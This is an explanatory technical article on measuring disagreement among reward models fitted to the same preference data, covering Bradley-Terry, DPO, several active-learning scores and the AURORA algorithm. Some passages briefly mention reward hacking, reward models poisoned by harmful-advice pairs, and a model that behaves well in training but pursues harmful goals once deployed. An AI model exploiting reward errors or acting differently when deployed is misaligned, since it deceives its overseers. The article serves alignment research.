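# Disagreement among reward models that fit the same preference data, as a measure of uncertainty about new contexts

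## Contexts, preference data and the many models that fit it

A reward model is a function that scores a response to a prompt. Preference data are records of which of two responses to the same prompt a person picked. Developers fit reward models to these data and use them to train language models towards the answers people prefer. Many different reward models can fit the same data about equally well, but they may rank different responses first on a prompt that nobody has labelled. Their disagreement measures how little the existing data settle about that prompt, and developers can use it to decide where another human judgement would help.

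Anyone who collects preference data in this way has to choose which prompt to label, which two responses to show the person, and whether to ask a person at all. Papers often treat these choices as one, but disagreement between fitted models is relevant to each in a different way.

### Comparisons and the Bradley-Terry model

A context is the situation in which a response must be chosen, which for a language model means the prompt. The term comes from contextual bandits, the study of repeated choice with partial feedback. *Contextual Bandits and Imitation Learning via Preference-Based Active Queries* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version in which a learner receives a context, selects two actions and decides whether to ask an expert which is better. A policy is a rule that picks a response, or a probability distribution over responses, for each context.

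Comparisons are easier to give than scores. A rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still know which of two answers is more accurate, an example from the textbook treatment in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). Getting from choices back to scores takes an assumption about how people choose, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance of preferring response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ in context $x$ depend only on the difference in reward $r$:

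$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\big)}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. A difference of 0 means a 50% preference, 1 means 73%, and 3 means 95%. Developers fit a reward model by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the choices people made. If the model assigns 73% to one option, the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose that option and 1.31 if they chose the other.

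Assuming that each response has a single score is restrictive. It rules out cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it means treating every rater's choices as noisy measurements of the same underlying reward.

### What the comparisons leave open

Suppose one model scores two responses in the same context 2 and 1, and another model scores them 7 and 6. Both predict a 73% preference for the first response, and no number of comparisons within that context can distinguish the models. More generally, adding to a reward any quantity $C(x)$ that depends only on the context leaves every Bradley-Terry prediction unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) calls rewards that differ only in this way equivalent and proves that they have the same optimal policy under the standard training objective.

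So the constant does not affect the choice of a response, but it distorts comparisons of raw scores across models. The two models above do not disagree, yet their scores for the first response are 5 points apart. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, point out that the median or the minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if each model has its own constant. They add a small penalty in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero, so that both models in the example would end near 0.5 and −0.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate uncertainty in reward models, adds the same penalty and describes it as a step practitioners often overlook.

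However, the penalty acts only on pairs in the training data, so nothing directly controls the constant in an unlabelled context. Comparing reward differences between responses to the same context is safer because the constant cancels. Sekhari and colleagues avoid the issue by working with a function of a context and two actions, such as a difference in rewards.

Preference data can't determine a constant added to the rewards of all responses to a context, because raters only compare responses to the same context. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies sequential tasks in which a labeller may compare any two stretches of behaviour, even a single step with an empty one. In that setting, unlimited comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise determine the reward of every possible step.

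Most of the ambiguity that matters in practice arises because the comparisons cover few contexts. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) formally defines a preference model as identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive dataset would suffice to recover a reward that leads to the same behaviour as the true one. Real datasets are finite and incomplete. If the longer response in every labelled pair is also the more accurate one, a model that scores length and a model that scores accuracy fit the data equally well. They disagree in contexts where the longest answer is wrong, and adding a constant to either model's scores does not remove the disagreement.

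Real reward models do disagree in this way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten reward models on the same preference data, all starting from the language model Gemma-2B-IT. The variance of the ten scores ranged from 3 to 14. Constant offsets between the models could account for some of that variance, so the paper also examined a quantity that would always be zero if the models differed only by such offsets. The variance of that quantity was also substantial.

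Eisenstein and colleagues report disagreement in reward models' choices, which is more telling than disagreement in their scores. They trained 25 small reward models per task and size, which differed only in their random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance elements of training). The 25 had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. For summaries of Reddit posts, the standard deviation of their accuracy was at most 0.8 percentage points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 sampled responses, they picked different ones more than half the time, both for summaries and for helpful dialogue. Some of these disagreements are probably between responses of almost equal quality, where a wrong choice matters little, but the figure alone does not separate them from the disagreements that matter more.

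### The consistent set

All the models in a chosen class that fit the preference data form the consistent set. If people never made mistakes or changed their minds, the definition would be simple. With $\mathcal{R}$ for the class and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ for the preferred and rejected response in comparison $i$, it is

$$V = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : r(x_i, y_i^+) > r(x_i, y_i^-) \text{ for every } i \,\}$$

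In learning theory, the version space is the set of all models that fit every label, which here means all reward models that fit every preference label. A new label can remove models from this set but can never add one.

Skalse and colleagues show that error-free labels provide information about the order of rewards but not their size. A reward model that fits such labels still fits them after every reward is doubled. Bradley-Terry noise fixes the scale, because a 73% split corresponds to a difference of 1 and an 88% split to a difference of 2. A developer can therefore learn more about scale from noisy answers than from perfect ones. Skalse and colleagues stress that this requires the noise to have the assumed form and enough answers to estimate the percentages.

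With noisy labels the strict definition breaks down. If 73 of 100 people prefer response A and 27 prefer response B, every model contradicts somebody and $V$ is empty. The remedy is a tolerance $\tau$. Writing $L(r)$ for the total penalty a model incurs on the data,

$$V_\tau = \{\, r \in \mathcal{R} : L(r) \le \min_{r' \in \mathcal{R}} L(r') + \tau \,\}$$

In the example, the best-fitting reward difference is about 1. With $\tau = 2$, the set contains every model whose reward difference is between roughly 0.56 and 1.46, which corresponds to a predicted preference for A of between 64% and 81%. In a context without labels, the data restrict the models only to the extent that the model class ties rewards there to rewards in labelled contexts.

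Sekhari and colleagues use a variant of this. They update an estimate of the preference function as labels arrive, and they keep a function in their set as long as its squared distance from those successive estimates, summed over the pairs the expert has compared, is below a threshold. Statisticians have a similar notion for ordinary classifiers, called the Rashomon set. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it as all models whose error is within a tolerance of a reference model's error. The right tolerance depends on the application.

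With preference data too, a looser tolerance or a richer class admits more models and so produces more disagreement from the same data. Agreement within a narrow class can be very weak evidence that the models are right, because the true reward may lie outside the class. No one can list the consistent set of a large neural network, so experiments usually replace it with an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models.

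### Policies as reward models

Some developers never train a separate reward model. Instead, they use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, to train the language model itself on the comparisons. One can still derive a reward from the resulting policy.

The derivation starts from the usual training objective, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model before preference training. The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

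$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. It is awkward to compute, as it sums over all possible responses, but it depends on the context alone. It is therefore one more constant of the kind that comparisons cannot identify, and it drops out of every reward difference. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, the scaled log-ratio can represent every class of equivalent rewards, so nothing is lost by working with policies.

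An invented context with three possible responses and $\beta = 0.5$ shows how this works:

| Response | Reference probability | Policy probability | Implied reward, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.05 | −0.35 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.55 | −0.19 |

The implied reward difference between A and B is 1.04, which corresponds to a 74% preference for A. We can now put this policy in the same consistent set as ordinary reward models and compare its reward differences with theirs. In the table, the policy's most likely answer is C, but its implied reward ranks A first because the reference policy already favoured C so heavily. Two policies can therefore have the same most likely answer while their implied rewards rank different responses first, so any study of disagreement between policies has to specify whether it compares most likely answers or implied rewards.

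### Lack of data and variation in the answers

Two models in the consistent set can give an average prediction of 50% for a pair of responses even when they disagree. One may predict a 90% preference for response A and the other 10%, or both may predict 50%. Only the first case, where the models disagree, gives a reason to collect more labels.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, and aleatoric uncertainty comes from variation in the answers themselves. RewardUQ separates them in a standard way, by splitting the label's total variance into the variance between the models' predictions and the average of the label variances those predictions imply. When two models predict 90% and 10%, the epistemic part is 0.16 and the aleatoric part is 0.09. When both predict 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25.

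The disagreement between the length model and the accuracy model from earlier is an example of epistemic uncertainty, because a few labels in contexts where the longest answer is wrong would eliminate one of them. Rafailov and colleagues measured an example of aleatoric uncertainty when they asked volunteers to compare summaries written by different systems. The volunteers agreed with each other 87% of the time when one system was a deliberately erratic version of the other, but only 65% of the time when both systems were good. A thousand more volunteers would make the 65% estimate more precise but would not raise the level of agreement.

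The line between the two depends on the statistical model. Bradley-Terry assumes one fixed reward and treats all variation in the answers as chance. If half the raters reliably want brief summaries and half want thorough ones, the model predicts the same 50% as it would if every rater had tossed a coin. Some researchers let the reward vary, which moves the predicted preferences towards 50%. RewardUQ keeps the reward fixed, so any uncertainty left in the reward model is epistemic by assumption.

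### Few labels, many contexts

Human comparisons are expensive. Sekhari and colleagues cite InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, which used only around 30,000 pieces of human feedback, a tiny amount compared with the text used to pretrain its base model. Public datasets have grown since. The three that RewardUQ uses for training hold about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 pairs, and one family of reward models it tests had already been trained on some 26 million. For datasets that large, developers use AI systems to help produce and curate the labels, which lowers the cost but introduces those systems' errors. Even 26 million pairs cover very little of what people might type.

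Behaviour in the remaining contexts therefore depends on how a model generalises. The UK AI Security Institute treats this as a basic problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The institute writes in *Learning Theory*, part of its research agenda, that "infinitely many functions can match that data while diverging elsewhere". Which function a network learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its architecture, optimiser and training schedule. In the institute's worst case, a model behaves exactly as its developers want in training but pursues something harmful once deployed. The institute lists as an open question under what conditions the true reward can be identified from any data a system could get and, if it can't, whether it could be bounded tightly enough to rule out catastrophic actions.

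*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) trained reward models on 1,000 synthetic pairs that favoured plausible but harmful advice over sound advice. The preference for harmful advice carried over to open-ended general questions outside the training data. Control models trained the same way on a harmless preference for politeness showed no such transfer. The experiment shows that a small set of labels can affect a model's judgements in new contexts, but it is not evidence about disagreement. Other models fitted to the same 1,000 pairs might well have made the same errors, in which case comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

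Accuracy on held-out comparisons offers limited reassurance about new contexts, since those comparisons usually come from the same source as the training data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) draws a similar lesson from the literature on reward hacking, in which a policy exploits errors in its reward model to earn high scores for bad answers. Skalse and colleagues observe that ambiguity about the reward does no harm where all the rewards compatible with the data lead to the same outcome. A developer who can collect only a few labels would therefore want to find the contexts where those rewards lead to different outcomes.

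## Yes-or-no and graded measures of disagreement on a context

To find the contexts where consistent models lead to different outcomes, a developer needs a score that requires no new labels. Most such scores come from active learning, the branch of machine learning in which the learner chooses which examples people label. These scores can rank the same contexts differently, as an invented example shows.

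Suppose the consistent set consists of four reward models that fit the preference data equally well. There are three unlabelled contexts, each with two possible responses, A and B. The table gives each model's reward for A minus its reward for B.

| Context | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 |

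In context 1, all four models prefer A, but by different margins. In context 2, two models prefer A and two prefer B, all by tiny margins. In context 3, three models mildly prefer A and the fourth strongly prefers B.

### Binary disagreement

A developer may only want to know whether the models disagree about the best response. The candidate responses are those that at least one consistent model ranks first, and binary disagreement is 1 if there is more than one of them:

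$$Y^*(x) = \{\arg\max_y r(x,y) : r \in V_\tau\}, \qquad D(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } |Y^*(x)| > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Context 1 has a score of 0, and contexts 2 and 3 each have a score of 1. Sekhari and colleagues analyse a learner that queries its expert for a comparison only when the score is 1.

The idea goes back to Cohn, Atlas and Ladner (1994), *Improving Generalization with Active Learning*, which studadies a learner that sorts points into two classes using error-free labels. Its region of uncertainty, which others call the region of disagreement, contains every point that two models consistent with the labels classify differently. A label from inside the region always eliminates at least one consistent model, while a label from outside eliminates none, because all consistent models already predict it. The true classification is itself consistent, so a consistent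 model can make mistakes only inside the region. Likewise, if the true reward is one of our four models, A is the better response in context 1.

As a shortcut, Cohn and colleagues considered training a single neural network and querying the points where it is uncertain, meaning its output is between 0.1 and 0.9. This captures the uncertainty of one trained network but misses the differences between that network and others that fit the data equally well. In their example, the class to be learned covers two separate areas, and the initial random sample has no positive examples from one of them. The network is confidently wrong about that area, so after ten rounds the method still hasn't queried any points there.

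One weakness of binary disagreement is that a single dissenting model is enough to trigger it. If 99 models gave a difference of 1 in context 3 and one gave −3, the score would still be 1. Binary disagreement also doesn't help a developer who can collect only one more label choose between context 2 and context 3.

### Vote entropy

Vote entropy takes account of how many models dissent. Each model votes for the response it ranks first. If $v_y(x)$ is the share of votes for response $y$, then

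$$VE(x) = -\sum_y v_y(x) \log v_y(x)$$

The score is zero when all the models agree and highest when their votes are evenly spread. With natural logarithms, it is 0 in context 1, 0.69 in context 2 and 0.56 in context 3.

Voting comes from *Query by committee* (Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, 1992), which trains a committee of models on the same data and requests a label for the example on which they disagree most. *Committee-Based Sample Selection For Probabilistic Classifiers* (Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, 1999) describes a simple version that draws two consistent models at random and requests a label if they disagree. Each decision is yes or no, but the probability of a yes is a graded score. In our example, this probability is 0 in context 1, 1/2 in context 2 and 3/8 in context 3, so it ranks the contexts in the same order as vote entropy.

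The original theory assumed error-free labels, and Argamon-Engelson and Dagan extended the method to noisy labels by sampling committee members according to their probability given the data. Their example is a coin that lands heads 55% of the time. A well-trained model always predicts heads and is wrong 45% of the time, but more flips won't improve its predictions. A learner that used that model's own confidence to choose examples would keep requesting labels. A committee of well-trained models would vote heads unanimously, so vote entropy would be zero.

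### Variance and width

Both scores so far ignore how large the differences are. The simplest way to include size is to take the variance of the reward difference. Writing $d_k$ for model $k$'s reward for A minus its reward for B, and $\bar d$ for the average over $K$ models,

$$\mathrm{Var}(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} (d_k - \bar d)^2$$

This gives 0.5, 0.01 and 3.

Some researchers take the variance of the predicted preference probabilities instead. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, do this for a prompt and a pair of responses. In our example, their measure gives 0.007, 0.0006 and 0.088 for contexts 1, 2 and 3. This is the same order as the variance of the reward difference gives, but the two measures can rank contexts differently when the reward differences are large. If we multiply every reward difference in context 1 by four, the variance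 of the reward difference rises from 0.5 to 8, well above that of context 3, but the variance of the probabilities falls almost to zero because every model now predicts at least a 98% probability that A is preferred.

The width is the largest gap between two consistent models' estimates of the same reward difference, counting only candidate responses:

$$w(x) = \max_{a,b \in Y^*(x)} \; \max_{r,r' \in V_\tau} \Big[ \big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big) - \big(r'(x,a)-r'(x,b)\big) \Big]$$

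Sekhari and colleagues use this quantity to steer how their learner explores. In our example it is 0 for context 1, 0.2 for context 2 and 4 for context 3. Context 1 scores 0 because A is its only candidate. Without the restriction to candidates, it would score 2, ten times as much as context 2.

### Mutual information

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) starts from the goal of choosing the question whose answer is expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right, as measured by Shannon entropy. This is difficult to compute directly because it requires a new distribution over models for every possible answer to every possible question.

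However, the expected reduction equals the mutual information between the answer and the model, and one can calculate that from the models' current predictions. Let $p_k$ be the probability that model $k$ gives to a person preferring A, and $\bar p$ the average over models. Then

$$I(x) = h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} h(p_k), \qquad h(p) = -p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the average prediction. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew which model was right, and it corresponds to the aleatoric part. In context 2, the average prediction is 50% and its entropy is 0.693, the maximum for two outcomes. But each model also predicts close to 50%, so the average entropy is 0.692 and the mutual information is about 0.001. In context 3, the average prediction is 56%, with nearly the same entropy of 0.686. The individual models are much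 more confident, with an average entropy of 0.484, so the mutual information is 0.20. In context 1, the mutual information is 0.03.

Houlsby and colleagues, writing partly about preferences, show that learning from comparisons is a form of classification in which each input is a pair of items. The formula does not depend on the kind of model they used, so it also works for an ensemble of neural reward models.

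BatchBALD, a popular method for selecting many questions at once, extends mutual information to a whole batch. *Big Batch Bayesian Active Learning by Considering Predictive Probabilities* (2025) reports that BatchBALD can fail to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and recommends working directly with the predicted probabilities.

### Expected loss

A developer who has to commit to one response may care most about how much reward the choice could forgo. If the four models are equally plausible, the expected loss from the best available commitment is

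$$\ell(x) = \min_y \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big[ \max_{y'} r_k(x,y') - r_k(x,y) \Big]$$

In context 1, choosing A loses nothing under any model. In context 2, it loses 0.1 under two of the four models, an average loss of 0.05 across the four. In context 3, it loses 3 under one model, an average of 0.75. Choosing B in context 3 loses 1 under each of the other three models, which also averages 0.75.

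Labels can reduce the loss in a context by at most the expected loss there, and a single noisy label reduces it by less. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison would reduce the expected loss from 0.75 to about 0.24 in context 3 and from 0.05 to 0.0475 in context 2. The reduction is about 200 times as large in context 3, although binary disagreement gives the two contexts the same score and vote entropy ranks context 2 higher.

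### Why the rankings differ

| Score | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary disagreement | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Vote entropy | 0 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Variance of reward difference | 0.5 | 0.01 | 3 |
| Width over candidates | 0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| Mutual information | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| Expected loss | 0 | 0.05 | 0.75 |

Vote entropy ranks context 2 first because it counts which response each model prefers but not how strongly. Two models that prefer different responses by a margin of 0.1 count as much as two that do so by a margin of 10.

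This problem is likely to be bigger for language models than the example suggests, because sampled responses often include paraphrases. Suppose all four models agree on the best answer to a question, but the sample contains four wordings of it and each model prefers a different one. Vote entropy is then 1.39, which is twice its value in context 2 and the maximum for four voters. The developer would learn very little from having a person compare two of the wordings. A developer can merge near-identical responses before counting votes, or use a score that includes the size of the difference.

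Houlsby and colleagues point out that a vote discards each model's confidence. In their experiments, voting usually did only slightly worse than mutual information, but it did poorly on an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points on the boundary between two classes. More labels in that block could not resolve the noise.

Language model researchers have added their own safeguards. *AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026) scores prompts by vote entropy but excludes pairs of responses for which the models' predictions have an average entropy above 0.6. This rule would drop context 2 and keep context 3. Formenti and colleagues count a reversed preference as an error only if the true preference differs clearly from 50%, since reversing two nearly equal responses does little harm.

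Variance has the opposite problem, because it counts differences between the models that don't affect which response they choose. It gives context 1 a score 50 times that of context 2, even though all the models choose A in context 1. Labeling context 1 would be wasted effort for someone who only wants the better response there.

Mutual information also ranks context 1 above context 2, but for a reason that is easier to defend. In context 1, model 2 predicts a 95% preference for A and model 3 predicts 73%, so a choice of B would be almost six times as likely under model 3 as under model 2. The label would therefore help to identify the right model, which could improve choices in other contexts. With the models in the order shown in the first table, one label in context 1 would lower the expected loss in context 3 from 0.75 to about 0.73. The expected loss in context 1, which is zero, does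 not reflect this small gain.

The scores also differ in how they treat unlikely models. Binary disagreement and width depend on the most extreme members of the consistent set. With 99 models at 1 and one at −3 in context 3, the width would still be 4, while vote entropy would fall to 0.06 and the expected loss to 0.03. A developer who worries about rare but serious errors might want these worst-case scores, but they are especially sensitive to the tolerance, since one extra model can change the result.

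### Judging models by their rewards or by their decisions

Variance and mutual information measure disagreement about rewards or the model, while votes and expected loss measure disagreement about what to do. Robotics researchers have argued at length about which kind of disagreement matters more.

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, argue for measuring disagreement by the decisions that weights lead to, rather than by the weights themselves. Their robot learns how much weight a user gives to features of a path by asking the user to compare two paths. Earlier methods chose questions that reduced uncertainty about the weights, but different weights can make the same path optimal. Wilde et al. drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated driving task. The errors in the weights were spread out evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths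 clustered around a few values. A robot could therefore ask many questions that refine its weights without changing how it drives.

Their alternative is based on regret. For two sets of weights that fit the answers so far, the robot finds the best path under each. The regret is the cost of one path under the other set of weights, divided by the lowest possible cost under those weights. The robot adds the two regrets and shows the user the pair of paths with the largest total. One of the two paths must be a poor choice if the other set of weights is correct, so the answer rules out a mistake that could be serious. The paths also differ in ways that matter to the user, which makes them easier to compare.

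*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) restates this regret as a difference in rewards. In that form, when a context has two responses and the models are equally plausible, the largest total equals the width, which is 0, 0.2 and 4 in our three contexts.

They also raise the practical objection that the method has to find the best behaviour for any reward function, which can be difficult for a robot. A language model developer can avoid this by scoring a fixed list of sampled responses and taking the highest-scoring one, but the list may not include the best possible response.

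Ellis and colleagues propose a more general approach. The developer first chooses a function $f(r,r')$ that measures how well two reward models agree in the ways that matter for the task. The score of a question $q$ with possible answers $z$ is then

$$S(q) = \sum_z \frac{\mathbb{E}_{r,r'}\big[P(z\mid q,r)\,P(z\mid q,r')\,f(r,r')\big]}{\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(z\mid q,r)\big]}$$

Here $r$ and $r'$ are independent draws from the models that are still plausible. The sum is the expected agreement between two such models after the person has answered. One choice of $f$ gives mutual information, which rewards certainty about the model's parameters regardless of their effect.

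Let $f$ be 1 if two models rank the same response first in context 3, and 0 otherwise. Before any new label, two random draws from our four models agree 62.5% of the time. A label in context 3 raises that to about 76%. A label in context 1 or context 2 leaves it at about 63%, even though context 1's mutual information score is about 20 times that of context 2.

Ellis and colleagues tested versions of $f$ that compare predicted choices, rankings of behaviours, or rewards after removing differences that don't affect the optimal policy. They were particularly interested in learning a reward from questions in one setting for use in another. In one simulation, a robot asked questions about one type of arm to learn where to place a spoon when feeding a patient, and the learned reward was then applied to a different arm. In another experiment, the questions compared Reddit comments about veterinary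 problems, and the test used comments about philosophy. Their approach beat mutual information in both experiments and in a synthetic task. Another version of the paper's abstract calls the information gain criterion "flawed".

That conclusion is stronger than the experiments justify. All the answers came from simulated users, including those about real Reddit comments, and the rewards had only a handful of parameters. Ellis and colleagues leave the extension to deep neural networks for future work. Mutual information was also computed without any information about the target setting, whereas the competing scores used examples from it. The comparison is good evidence that a developer who knows where a reward model will be used should take that into account, but weaker evidence about what to do when the use is unknown.

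The main reply to the case for decisions is that a reward model may be used for more than the policy it first trains. A developer might use it to train a larger language model, or to choose between responses that nobody has generated yet. Houlsby and colleagues defend information-based scores on similar grounds, since the learner may not know the relevant losses or test cases in advance. In their experiments, the decision-based method that came closest to mutual information needed a median of 1.4 more labels to reach the same performance, even though it had access to the test inputs and mutual information did not.

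Whether a difference in rewards changes a decision depends on how the developer uses the reward. In context 1, a policy that always takes the highest-scoring response picks A under all our models. But under the usual training objective, a policy gives each response a probability that depends on its reward. If A and B start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, that policy picks A 73% of the time under model 3 and 95% of the time under model 2. So the variance in context 1 reflects a difference in that policy's behaviour.

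I think there is a good case for measuring disagreement about decisions when labels are scarce and the policy and its likely prompts are known. Disagreement about rewards deserves more weight when a reward model will have several uses. The framework of Ellis and colleagues allows a compromise, because $f$ can compare rankings over a broad set of responses instead of only the top choice, but someone still has to choose which responses to include.

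### From pairs of responses to a context

When a context has only two responses, a score for the pair is also a score for the context. Real prompts have many possible responses. Twenty sampled responses form 190 pairs, and variance and mutual information score each pair separately, so the pair scores must be combined into one score for the context. Vote entropy and expected loss don't need this step because they already cover all the responses.

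One option is to take the maximum over pairs. This finds the most contested comparison, but that comparison may involve only responses that no model ranks first. Consider a fourth context with three responses. All four models give A a reward of 5. They give B rewards of 1.5, −1.5, 1.5 and −1.5, and C the same rewards with the signs reversed. The variance of the difference between B and C is 9, three times the highest variance in the original example, even though every model ranks A first by a wide margin.

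Averaging over pairs doesn't solve the problem, since the mean variance in this context is still 4.5. Averaging can also hide an important disagreement. Suppose there are 20 responses, the models disagree only about B's reward, and every difference involving B has a variance of 3. B appears in 19 of the 190 pairs, so the average is 0.3, which is far too low if B might be the best response.

A third option is to consider only candidate responses, as the width does, or to compare the response with the highest average reward against each alternative. Both would leave out the disagreement about B and C in the fourth context. This suits a developer who will use only the top response, but it discards information about the rest of the ranking that could matter in later training.

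The score used to choose a context can differ from the score used to choose a pair of responses within it. Singhal and colleagues choose the context by vote entropy, then pair the response that one model scores highest with the response that gives the highest variance of the reward difference.

All of these scores depend on which responses the developer samples. If a response on which the models disagree has a 1% chance of appearing in each draw, a sample of 20 responses will include it only 18% of the time. With a 5% chance, the sample will include it 64% of the time. The models can appear to agree on a prompt simply because the policy rarely produces the response on which they disagree.

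Sampling more responses can only raise the maximum variance or leave it unchanged, but it can raise or lower binary disagreement. In context 3, a new response that all four models rank above A and B would reduce the binary score from 1 to 0, even though the models would still disagree about A and B. A policy's responses also change during training, so the score for a prompt can change even if the reward models don't.

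Another approach is to search for responses that the reward models disagree about. Formenti and colleagues train one language model to answer a prompt and a second to write an alternative that maximises the variance in the predicted preferences. They penalise both models for moving too far from a reference model, partly to preserve the quality of the responses. This search can find disagreements that ordinary sampling would miss, but it estimates something close to the worst case for a prompt. A developer who wants to know how often users will encounter such responses still needs to sample from the policy those users will use.

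## Theory: asking only when the consistent models disagree

Suppose prompts reach a system one at a time and each needs an immediate response. For each prompt, the developer can choose whether to pay a person to compare two responses. The simplest rule based on disagreement is to request a comparison whenever the consistent models disagree about which response is best. Under certain assumptions, theorists can prove upper bounds on both the number of comparisons requested under this rule and the reward lost.

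### A threshold on a line

In a simple example, each context is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and has two possible responses, A and B. B is better when the number is above 0.5, and A is better when it is below. The learner knows that there is a threshold but not where it is, and the people who answer its questions never make mistakes.

Let $L$ be the highest context in which A has won so far and $R$ the lowest in which B has won, with $L = 0$ and $R = 1$ at the start. Every threshold between $L$ and $R$ fits the labels. If a new context is below $L$ or above $R$, all the consistent models pick the same response and the learner does not ask. If it falls between them, the models disagree, so the learner asks, and the answer moves either $L$ or $R$ to the new context.

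A label outside the interval would not have moved either end. So $L$ and $R$ are always where they would be if people had labelled every context so far, and this makes the questions easy to count. When context number $t$ arrives, the distance from 0.5 down to $L$ is more than $s$ only if all $t-1$ earlier contexts missed the stretch of length $s$ just below 0.5. That has probability $(1-s)^{t-1}$, so the average distance is

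$$\int_0^{1/2} (1-s)^{t-1}\,ds = \frac{1-2^{-t}}{t}$$

The average distance up to $R$ is the same. The chance that context $t$ falls between them is therefore $2(1-2^{-t})/t$, which is 1 for the first context, 3/4 for the second and about 1/50 for the hundredth. Adding up over $T$ contexts gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{2(1-2^{-t})}{t} \approx 2\ln T - 0.23$$

For 1,000 contexts this is 13.6, or about 14 questions. Each tenfold increase in contexts adds only 4.6, so a million contexts would take about 27.

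After 1,000 contexts, the interval between $L$ and $R$ has an average length of 0.002. Labelling 14 contexts at random would leave an interval of 0.13, about 67 times as long. (A learner that could choose from a pool of contexts could do better still, by repeatedly asking about the middle of the interval.)

The result depends on contexts arriving at random. If an opponent presented contexts that approached 0.5 from above, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.75, each would fall between $L$ and $R$ and trigger a question. The result also depends on error-free answers. If one person wrongly preferred B at 0.3, the learner would then choose B in every context above 0.3 and never ask about those contexts again.

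### How AURORA works

AURORA, the algorithm of Sekhari and colleagues, allows for noisy answers and for contexts in any order, even one designed to cause trouble. Its functions $f(x,a,b)$ estimate how much better response $a$ is than response $b$ in context $x$, for example as the difference between two rewards that each lie between 0 and 1. For each context, the algorithm goes through these steps:

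1. A regression routine supplies its current estimate of the true function. Theorists call such a routine a regression oracle, although it only makes predictions and has nothing to do with the expert who supplies the labels.
2. The learner forms the consistent set, using a tolerance $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in the training objective for language models).
3. It lists the candidate responses.
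4. If there is only one candidate, the learner gives that response, does not ask, and leaves the estimate as it is.
5. If there are several, it draws two of them at random, asks the expert to compare them, and passes the answer to the regression routine.

With $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the comparisons that the expert has made so far and $\hat f_i$ for the routine's estimate just before answer number $i$, the consistent set is

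$$\Big\{ f \in \mathcal{F} : \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big|\hat f_i(q_i) - f(q_i)\big|^2 \le \beta \Big\}$$

The tolerance has to be large enough to keep the true function in the set. The regression routine comes with a guarantee that its total penalty exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most a slowly growing amount $\Upsilon$. For a finite class, $\Upsilon$ is about the logarithm of the number of functions. If the routine's estimates had been far from the truth in many comparisons, the truth would have beaten them by more than that. This limits their total squared distance from the truth, and with an allowance for luck in the answers the limit becomes

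$$\beta = \frac{4\Upsilon}{\alpha} + \frac{16+24\alpha}{\alpha^2} \ln\frac{4\ln T}{\delta}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the range of possible differences. For differences between −1 and 1, $\alpha$ is 0.197. With this tolerance, the true function stays in the set throughout with probability at least $1-\delta$.

The formula gives a very cautious tolerance. With 1,000 contexts and $\delta$ = 5%, the second term alone is about 3,380. Each comparison adds at most 4 to the sum in the definition of the set, so the first 846 comparisons could not rule out any function. A learner using this tolerance would ask about most of the 1,000 contexts. The theory is therefore informative about how the number of questions grows, but a practical version would need a much smaller tolerance, which would lose the formal guarantee.

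The learner uses the width only to draw the pair, not to decide whether to ask. Each candidate $a$ is the best response under some consistent function $f$, so $f$ does not rate the truly best response above $a$. If the true reward function rates that response above $a$ by some margin, then it and $f$ differ by at least that margin on the reward gap between the two responses. The width is therefore an upper bound on the reward that the learner loses by giving any candidate.

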